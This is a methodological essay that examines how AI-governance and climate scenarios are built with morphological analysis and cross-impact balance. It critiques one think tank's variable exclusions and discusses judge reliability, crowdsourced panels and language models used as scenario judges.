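The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It chose morphological analysis because the method can handle more than two axes, and it cites Norway's security planning and GO-Science's scenarios as precedents. It reports 25 candidate variables but lists only 22. It kept nine that it considered relevant to major decisions and as causally independent of one another as possible.

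| Variable | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably performs tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer check the work |
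| Narrow US lead | The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to outpace each other |
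| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, have a binding framework that restricts the most advanced AI |

Nine binary variables give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The centre's team looked for pairs and triplets of conditions that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four exclusions.

| Excluded combination | Reason | Type of reason |
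|---|---|---|
| No automated research and no scalable alignment | Misalignment is less dangerous if AI remains less capable | Relevance |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead and no agreement | The two conditions on developers cannot both hold while companies lead AI development | Inconsistency, given an assumption |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Cases with misuse matter more for policy | Relevance |
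| Escalating rivalry without automated research | Governments would not make AI a security priority without rapid research gains | Plausibility |

The exclusions fall into three groups that share no variables, so the numbers of combinations left in each group can be multiplied. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations, of which five remain. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement also have eight, of which seven remain. Open-weight models and guardrails have four, of which three remain. The useful agents variable appears in no exclusion, so both its levels remain. This leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations, or 41% of the field, the same share as in the British exercise of 2023.

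If the centre had applied only the two exclusions that concern what could happen, 336 combinations would have remained, 126 more than it kept. It gave no reason to consider those 126 impossible. The centre says it dropped open-weight models without misuse partly to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Anyone who used its list of 210 as a full set of possible futures would therefore be adopting a choice that the centre made for a particular audience.

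### Do the four exclusions hold up?

The exclusion about alignment removes the worlds in which AI research is not automated and alignment is unsolved, so every remaining world without automated research has solved alignment. That is probably the less likely outcome, because the solution must work even for AI that humans cannot supervise, and researchers in these worlds have had less help from AI in finding it. If alignment matters little in a world of weaker AI, it would be better to give the variable a third level, "not relevant", like the off-switch that Ritchey recommends. This would keep the same number of combinations without assuming an implausible success.

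The exclusion about the front-runner follows from the definitions only if the front-runner is American. An American developer that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, so the US lead is not narrow. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, the leading American developer is behind and therefore "less than a year ahead" of China, so both conditions are true. The exclusion removes 30 combinations that would otherwise have survived, including a large Chinese lead without an international agreement, which Western governments would presumably want to plan for.

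The centre also describes the US lead inconsistently. Its list of variables defines a narrow lead as less than one year, but its explanation of the exclusion describes the lead as at least one year. The centre surely intended the first definition, because under the second an American front-runner would easily satisfy both conditions, and the exclusion would remove one of the most ordinary futures in the field.

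The exclusion about open-weight models contains a similar slip. The centre says it left out the case without large-scale misuse, but the pair it prints is open-weight models with failed guardrails, which is the case in which misuse happens. The total is 210 either way, because each version removes one of the four combinations, but the printed version would delete the futures that the centre wanted to keep.

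Correcting the pair would not fully solve this problem, because the guardrails variable concerns closed models and biological design tools. It cannot properly represent a world in which companies protect their closed models perfectly but criminals misuse a model that anyone can download and modify. A separate variable for whether large-scale misuse occurs would be clearer.

The claim that rivalry requires automated research is the most important of the four for governance, and the most doubtful. Governments can start a race because of what they expect a technology to do. The United States began the Manhattan Project before anyone had built an atomic bomb, partly because it feared Germany would build one first. Similarly, a government that believes automated research would bring a decisive advantage has a reason to spend billions before automation arrives. In the centre's own "Arms Race" storyline,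 a state-backed training run produces a noticeable leap in automation, so the state is involved before that leap.

The Government Office for Science wrote in June 2026 that more capable AI increasingly drives arms race dynamics "as we see today", while treating full automation of AI research as yet to happen. This is only moderate evidence against the exclusion, because the centre's definition of rivalry requires huge projects on both sides and its threshold for automated research is a threefold speed-up, well short of full automation. A defender could also argue that the pair could not last, since governments would lose interest if the expected gains never came, but that is an argument about stability, which belongs in CIB. Restoring the pair would add 42 combinations, including the worrying case in which two governments badly damage their relations over a breakthrough that never happens.

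The four exclusions also omit a pair of outcomes that is a better candidate for exclusion. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI makes AI research as a whole three times faster but cannot reliably perform the ordinary office tasks that define useful agents. Excluding this pair would leave 126 combinations. The pair may be possible, because AI progress is uneven and systems tend to be strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming. But it needs at least as much explanation as a race without automated research.

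Together, the exclusions remove more combinations with slow AI progress than with rapid progress. AI research is automated in half of the original 512 combinations but in 168 of the remaining 210, or 80%. A team grouping the remaining combinations into scenarios will therefore find far more material for rapid progress than for slow progress. The 80% is a share of combinations, not an estimate of how likely automation is.

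### Rivalry and agreement apart, capacity out of sight

Unlike GO-Science, the Centre for Future Generations gave rivalry and international agreement separate variables. None of its published exclusions rules out two governments racing each other while a binding agreement restricts the most advanced AI, and 48 of the 210 combinations include both. The strict verdicts for the running field did exclude this pair.

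None of the 22 listed candidate variables measures domestic capacity, meaning a government's ability to inspect or stop a developer. Domestic capacity enters the analysis through the definition of rivalry, which counts very large projects as evidence. These projects can be investments of more than $10 billion, nationalisations of AI companies or far-reaching partnerships with them. A government that nationalises its developers to outpace a rival therefore raises the rivalry variable, but no variable records the control it gains. If it nationalised them to protect its citizens, no variable would record the change.

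The running field has separate definitions of capacity and rivalry to avoid this kind of built-in correlation. The correlation also prevents a useful comparison, because the centre's variables don't distinguish a racing world where governments only fund their developers from one where governments control what those developers do.

The binary levels hide other differences. The agreement variable is "no" both when the two governments have a channel for reporting AI incidents and when they don't communicate at all. Three levels for each of the nine variables would have given 19,683 combinations instead of 512, which is a strong argument for keeping most of them binary. But a team could add a third level to agreement alone, for a total of 768.

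### From 210 combinations to the published stories

The Centre for Future Generations next grouped the remaining combinations by judgement, asking which world states a scenario set had to include. One was an escalating contest between the United States and China. In the typical version, research is automated, the US lead is narrow and there is no treaty. Twelve of the 210 combinations have these three features as well as rivalry. They differ in whether agents are useful, whether alignment is solved, and what happens with open-weight models and guardrails.

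The team then considered whether such differences would change policymakers' decisions. If not, it folded them into other scenarios. The procedure is sensible, but the result depends on that judgment. Whether anyone can reliably control the AI that two rivals are racing to build seems important enough to split the group in two.

This process produced ten initial narratives, which the centre revised heavily. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on the drafts. The team had at first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the team wrote both endings. No variable in the field distinguishes war from a standoff, so both endings could come from the same combination. The team added another ending to its "Takeoff" story in response to the release of competitive Chinese open-weight models, including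 DeepSeek's.

The centre also reused a variable it had discarded. The team had classified a Chinese move against Taiwan as an upstream cause, which affects the core variables without being one of them. An invasion of Taiwan later appeared in the ending called "Hot War", where it disrupts chip supplies and slows the growth of AI training.

These revisions probably improved the stories, but they also mean that the morphological field no longer explains the final set. A reader who wants to know why only some futures became stories can reconstruct the step from 512 to 210 almost exactly, but has to take the later steps largely on trust.

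### A design based on ratings of single levels

Kilian and colleagues had earlier planned a much larger field, with 14 variables and 47 levels, giving more than 15 million configurations. It treated race dynamics and international governance as separate variables. Too many configurations would have passed the consistency check for anyone to group them by reading, so the original design relied on a survey and a clustering algorithm.

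Survey participants rated each level for plausibility and for its effect on risk. A value for each pair was then calculated from the average ratings of its two levels, and the algorithm grouped similar values into classes of scenarios. This is much less work for the experts, who judge 47 levels instead of about 1,000 pairs.

Ratings of individual levels don't show whether two levels can coexist. Suppose experts give binding agreements and intense rivalry a 50% chance each. These ratings would be the same whether the two always occur together or never do. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance of both, which is right only if the two are independent.

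The survey could not establish which pairs were consistent, however many people answered it, so the design also included a cross-consistency assessment. At two minutes a pair, judging 1,000 pairs would take about 33 hours. Ritchey's practice of skipping unconnected variables would shorten this.

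## How reliable the judgements are

CCA and CIB both turn expert opinions into a list of futures. The calculations are exact, so errors in the list come from the opinions or from the definitions behind them.

In CCA, a single wrong exclusion is enough to delete a configuration. If a group mistakenly excludes 2% of the possible pairs at random, a possible configuration of three variables (three pairs) has a 94% chance of surviving. The chance falls to 74% with six variables (15 pairs) and 48% with nine (36 pairs), so the group would lose about half of the possible futures in a nine-variable field.

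It is hard to establish how often real groups make such mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from climate and energy research, and much of it concerns CIB.

### The climate panel's storylines

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, published a widely used set of emissions scenarios. Six modelling teams developed 40 scenarios from four storylines, called A1, A2, B1 and B2. The storylines resemble a two-by-two matrix. The letter shows whether economic or environmental priorities dominate, and the number shows whether the world becomes more global or more regional. The panel treated all 40 scenarios as equally valid and gave none a probability.

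Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used CIB to score the assumptions in these storylines. CIB can also combine the same assumptions in a very large number of other ways and rank the results by consistency. Schweizer and Kriegler found that the four storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, adds that several fully consistent scenarios were missing from the panel's set.

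The A1 family did include a fossil-intensive group of scenarios, along with a balanced group and a mostly non-fossil one. But heavy fossil fuel use could occur under several kinds of politics and economic growth, and a set with too few of these combinations gives policymakers a narrow idea of how a carbon-intensive world might come about.

The re-analysis is good evidence that experienced writers can overlook coherent futures and publish less coherent ones. *Telling better stories* (Kemp-Benedict, 2012), a commentary on the re-analysis, concluded that CIB should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios.

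Schweizer and Kriegler measured the four storylines against a matrix of judgements. If a storyline gets a low score, either it is incoherent or some of the judgements are wrong, and the calculation cannot show which. Another group of experts might have ranked the storylines differently.

The re-analysis also provides no evidence that CIB forecasts better than intuition. Even if emissions later followed a path that only CIB had listed, this could be because its list was longer. In the running example, a configuration drawn at random would be on the strict consistency check's list 81% of the time, compared with 25% for the worked CIB example. A fair test would have teams publish their lists in advance for many questions, then compare how often each method succeeded with the share of configurations it had kept.

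### Thirteen reports from users of the method

Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, collected what researchers had written about the strengths and difficulties of CIB in 13 reports. They sorted the statements into seven categories of each. (The rows of the table are not matched pairs.)

| Reported strengths | Reported difficulties |
|---|---|
| More coherent storylines | It takes a lot of time |
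| A more complete set of futures | Only a limited number of variables is feasible |
| Greater transparency | Excluding inconsistent futures can narrow the debate |
| Less subjectivity | Some subjectivity remains |
| Insights into how factors interact | It cannot replace quantitative models, and complex interactions are hard to include |
| A lasting record of experts' reasoning | Inexperienced or poorly prepared participants make mistakes |
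| Easier discussion across disciplines | It needs other methods before and after it |

These judgements are opinions, mostly from people who had chosen to use or study the method, and the review's lead author invented it. These researchers had little reason to exaggerate the method's difficulties, so the difficulties they report are more informative than the strengths.

Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quote a warning from Kemp-Benedict that the worldviews of the people who fill in the matrix influence the results, and that the formal procedure can hide this. They also report that a group's consensus may be only a majority vote, or may reflect who has power in the group. In one project, one of the two expert groups adapted easily to the method and the other was reluctant, so the same instructions can produce judgements of uneven quality.

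The review cites three case studies, including the climate re-analysis, that compared CIB with intuitive scenario writing. According to the review, they seem to confirm that CIB regularly finds futures that intuitive writers miss. In another project, CIB was valuable because it restricted the combinations of assumptions to a meaningful set, when combining them freely would have given misleading conclusions.

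Three case studies are a small sample, and this kind of comparison can favour CIB. If researchers divide the subject into variables and then look for missing combinations, they judge the intuitive writers against a list those writers never saw. The writers may have covered differences that the variables leave out, such as the two endings of the "Arms Race" story from the Centre for Future Generations.

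Comparisons of CCA, CIB and a two-by-two matrix on the same question are even harder to find. A convincing comparison would give similar teams the same briefing and time, and assign each team a method at random. Policymakers could then test a plan against the scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. The number of serious weaknesses they found in the plan would be a better measure of success than the consistency of the scenarios.

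### Can outsiders check the reasoning?

If nobody can verify a judgement against the future, it helps if other people can at least examine the reasons for it. Kosow calls this traceability and divides it into four questions:

- Which future developments did the team consider?
- How did it assume they would influence one another?
- How did it put each scenario together?
- Why did it choose these scenarios and not others?

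She examined two projects that combined CIB with computer simulation, one on the environment in Germany in 2030 and one on water management in Lima in 2040. She drew on 32 interviews, project documents and her own observation. In both projects, people could easily trace which developments the team had considered. Outsiders and people unfamiliar with the methods had much more trouble with the other three questions.

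This weakens one of the main arguments for formal methods, that they leave an audit trail. A minister or a journalist cannot use the record to challenge the result if only specialists can follow it. In Kosow's cases, the assumed influences became hidden again when the teams turned the raw results into stories and numbers. An AI governance team could reduce the problem by printing the two or three most important judgements next to each story. For a world with strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry, the team might print, "This world lasts only if rivalry leads governments to tighten control of their own developers."

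Kosow's other criterion is consistency, which she assesses within a scenario, across a set of scenarios, between a scenario's written and numerical versions, and between the models behind those versions. Consistency within scenarios and across the set was high in both projects. But she also notes that using CIB correctly is enough to make a scenario internally consistent in CIB's sense. High consistency therefore shows that the team followed the procedure, but it would be just as high if the scores were wrong.

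The Lima team deliberately abandoned the CIB structure in one of its four scenarios to keep participants' support for the set. That may have been sensible, but it means that the four scenarios did not all pass the same test.

Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) defend CIB on philosophical grounds. They distinguish seven meanings of "objective", consider which are appropriate for scenario work, and argue that CIB is more objective than traditional approaches. Their argument is plausible for the calculation, since anyone with the same matrix gets the same list, but it doesn't establish whether a second group of experts would produce the same matrix.

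Much of the evidence for CIB comes from people who developed or promoted it. Schweizer co-wrote the climate re-analysis and the philosophical defence. Kosow worked at ZIRIUS, where the method is based, and co-wrote the review of 13 reports. They write openly about difficulties, but studies by people with no stake in the method would be more persuasive.

### Do separate judges agree?

The most direct test of reliability is to have two groups judge the same pairs independently. Few results of such tests have been published for either CCA or CIB, so a team can't look up a typical rate of agreement and has to measure its own.

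The percentage of pairs on which the groups agree is a misleading measure when most pairs are possible. Suppose Team A uses the strict verdicts for the running field, which exclude pairing binding coordination with either weak capacity or intense rivalry. Team B excludes pairing the absence of coordination with either strong capacity or low rivalry, because it thinks that a government with strong capacity would always reach some agreement with its counterparts, and that great powers on good terms would too.

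The teams agree on 23 of the 27 pairs, or 85%, and each keeps 22 configurations. But they exclude none of the same pairs, and they have only 17 configurations in common.

Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each team calls 25 of the 27 pairs possible, so chance agreement is (25/27)² + (2/27)², or about 86%. Kappa is then about −0.08, slightly worse than chance. If the teams had agreed on one of their two exclusions, agreement would have risen only from 85% to 93%, but kappa would have risen to 0.46. With so few exclusions, one verdict changes kappa a lot, so the teams should also compare the excluded pairs one by one.

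Averaging the judgements or taking a vote can hide disagreement in CIB. For the disputed score, suppose three of five experts think that intense rivalry weakens capacity by 1, and two think it strengthens capacity by 1. Both the vote and the average favour weaker capacity, so the world with strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry disappears from the list. If one expert in the majority changes sides, that world returns and the one with weak capacity disappears. The team could keep both worlds by running the two opinions separately. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues say that separate analyses of dissenting worldviews may be necessary in such cases, and they cite a study that used them.

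Another approach is to ask many more people. To avoid small panels dominated by senior decision-makers, Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (*Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, 2026) recruited renewable energy experts through a post on the social network X that linked to an online survey. They also reduced the work by first selecting the most critical factors from published research, and each factor had only two levels, low and high.

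A larger panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes and gives researchers enough answers to measure how much people disagree, but it does not remove a bias that most respondents share. People who follow hashtags about renewable energy may be unusually enthusiastic about it, and a post about AI treaties might mostly attract people who already want one.

Thompson and colleagues describe their results as best-case, base-case and worst-case scenarios. This pattern might reflect how the factors interact, but respondents may also assume that desirable things go together, and so score a high level of one factor as promoting a high level of almost every other. A crowd judging AI governance could produce a composite axis by making the same assumption. The team could check for this by including a few influences that specialists expect to have the opposite sign.

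### Language models as judges

Language models can judge hundreds of pairs quickly and write a reason for each. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Claude only supplied arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers then scored the pair from 0 to 3.

They used two morphological fields, one for politics, economics and society, and one for technology.

| | Society | Technology |
|---|---|---|
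| Possible combinations | 16 | 360 |
| Pairs judged | 20 | 113 |
| Lowest score kept | 2 | 3 |
| Pairs excluded | 8 | 50 |
| Combinations left | 3 | 11 |

A pair rated as moderately consistent would thus be kept in the first field but not in the second. The researchers say they applied a stricter criterion to technology, but the 11 remaining combinations therefore depend on the cut-off as well as on the judgements. A team that uses graded scores should repeat the selection with a different cut-off and report which scenarios change.

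The researchers say that Claude saved them significant time but made some wrong assessments. They scored the pairs after reading its arguments, so it is hard to tell how much those arguments influenced them. A persuasive but wrong argument could lead a reviewer to accept a pair they would otherwise have rejected. To measure this effect, reviewers could score a random sample of pairs before seeing what Claude wrote.

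Ross and Ross (2026) gave a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, nearly the whole task in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer-reviewed. The model played five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, then to reach a consensus on every item and explain it.

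The simulated panel chose 15 variables with three levels each. Scoring every influence in both directions requires 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, which would take a human group 63 hours at two minutes per score. The model gave each score a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross converted these ratings into margins of error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest, on a scale from −3 to +3. They ran 10,000 simulations to 2050 with randomly altered scores.

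More of the simulated pathways were in line with net zero by 2050 than at the start. A second panel, in which the model played ten stakeholders, chose a pathway that reaches net zero with a limited role for hydrogen and where climate policy tightens only late. This panel had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero, so its choice is poor evidence of what real stakeholders would want.

Ross and Ross do not report a comparison with a human panel. They tested how well the results withstand random errors, but the model had supplied the scores, the confidence ratings and the size of some of those errors. If the model gave a wrong score a high confidence rating, the simulations would have changed that score only slightly.

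The five experts were also not independent. When one model writes every part of a debate, the participants share its knowledge and blind spots, so their consensus adds little evidence beyond a single answer. Ross and Ross mention using different models as the experts, which would help. But different models are trained on much of the same text, so they might all repeat the common assumption that an arms race weakens regulation.

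Ross and Ross rightly say that the transcripts make it possible to examine every decision, which is rare in scenario work. But the transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, which would take almost 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so most users would check only a sample.

The strongest reason to use a model as a judge is that it costs little to run repeatedly. Few human panels would fill in the same matrix 20 times, but a model can, with the variables reordered and the questions reworded each time. People should first check any score whose sign changes between runs. Stable scores are less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. To estimate how often the model is wrong, a team would still need human experts to judge a random sample of pairs independently.

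### Varying the disputed judgements

For CCA, the team can reverse one exclusion at a time and count the configurations that return. The four exclusions by the Centre for Future Generations left 210 of 512 combinations. Reversing each one separately gives very different results:

| Exclusion reversed | Combinations that return |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models without large-scale misuse | 70 |
| No automated research and no scalable alignment | 42 |
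| Escalating rivalry without automated research | 42 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead and no agreement | 30 |

The first two exclusions are about relevance to policymakers, which evidence about the world cannot settle. The other two are based on what could happen, and the one about rivalry has the larger effect, so the experts should spend more time on it.

For CIB, the team can add random errors to the scores, as Ross and Ross did. The next table shows the results for the invented scores in the worked example with two levels per variable. Every score, including the zeros, gets an independent, normally distributed error, and the scores for opposite levels still add up to zero. The percentages show how often a configuration is consistent under both opinions about how rivalry affects capacity.

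| Configuration | Rivalry weakens capacity, error 0.5 | Rivalry weakens capacity, error 1 | Rivalry strengthens capacity, error 0.5 | Rivalry strengthens capacity, error 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, binding, low | 92% | 65% | 92% | 65% |
| Weak, none, intense | 85% | 58% | 7% | 18% |
| Strong, none, intense | 7% | 14% | 78% | 44% |

"Error" here means standard deviation. The percentages measure how well each scenario withstands mistakes in the scores, not how likely it is to happen.

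The well-governed world holds up equally well under both opinions, but the other two depend heavily on which opinion is right. A team that started from the first opinion and added errors of 0.5 would find the world with strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry in only 7% of its simulations, and might dismiss it. Under the second opinion, the figure is 78%. Adding random errors is useful when experts are unsure how strong an influence is, but a disagreement about its direction requires a separate run for each opinion.

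The best way to find such disagreements is to have separate groups judge the pairs and write down their reasons before they meet. Many differences will be about definitions, which the groups can fix together. If they still disagree, the team can process each group's matrix separately and mark which scenarios appear on every list and which appear on only some. Forcing a consensus would hide where the groups' judgements differ.

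### Checking against what has already happened

A configuration that has occurred must be possible, even if the experts judged it impossible. This is the only completely reliable check on an exclusion, and it takes little effort. For example, if the strict coding of late 2026 is right, three pairs are possible: weak capacity with no coordination, weak capacity with intense rivalry, and no coordination with intense rivalry. Nine real cases with no pair in common would be enough to prove that all 27 pairs in the running field are possible.

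*Projections of Earth's technosphere* passes the most basic version of this check, because the combinations that match present-day Earth survive in both of its fields. However, the researchers excluded every combination with "rule by none", which includes the absence of any organised global politics. No global political organisation existed for most of human history, so at least one of those combinations must once have been real. The researchers could reply that they were judging whether such a world could continue for the next thousand years with modern technology. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the exclusions a judgement about what is plausible in the future, which a critic can dispute.

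The check works only if the real case meets the same definitions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests that binding coordination and intense rivalry might coexist in the running example, but it does not prove that they can, because it did not limit AI. With so few host governments to observe, most historical evidence about AI governance will have to come from such analogies.

For the same reason, a pair that has never occurred may still be possible. Before September 2026, the United States and China had not announced a channel for AI incidents. An analyst who took that as proof that such a channel was impossible would have excluded a scenario that occurred a few weeks later.

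In CIB, observing an inconsistent configuration once doesn't refute the scores, because the configuration may be about to change, but it counts against them if the configuration lasts a long time. Suppose the scores put weak capacity under pressure to become strong, and the experts expect this to take about three years. If capacity is still weak after six years while rivalry and coordination have stayed the same, the team should revise either the scores or the expected speed. It can do this fairly only if it wrote down both at the start.
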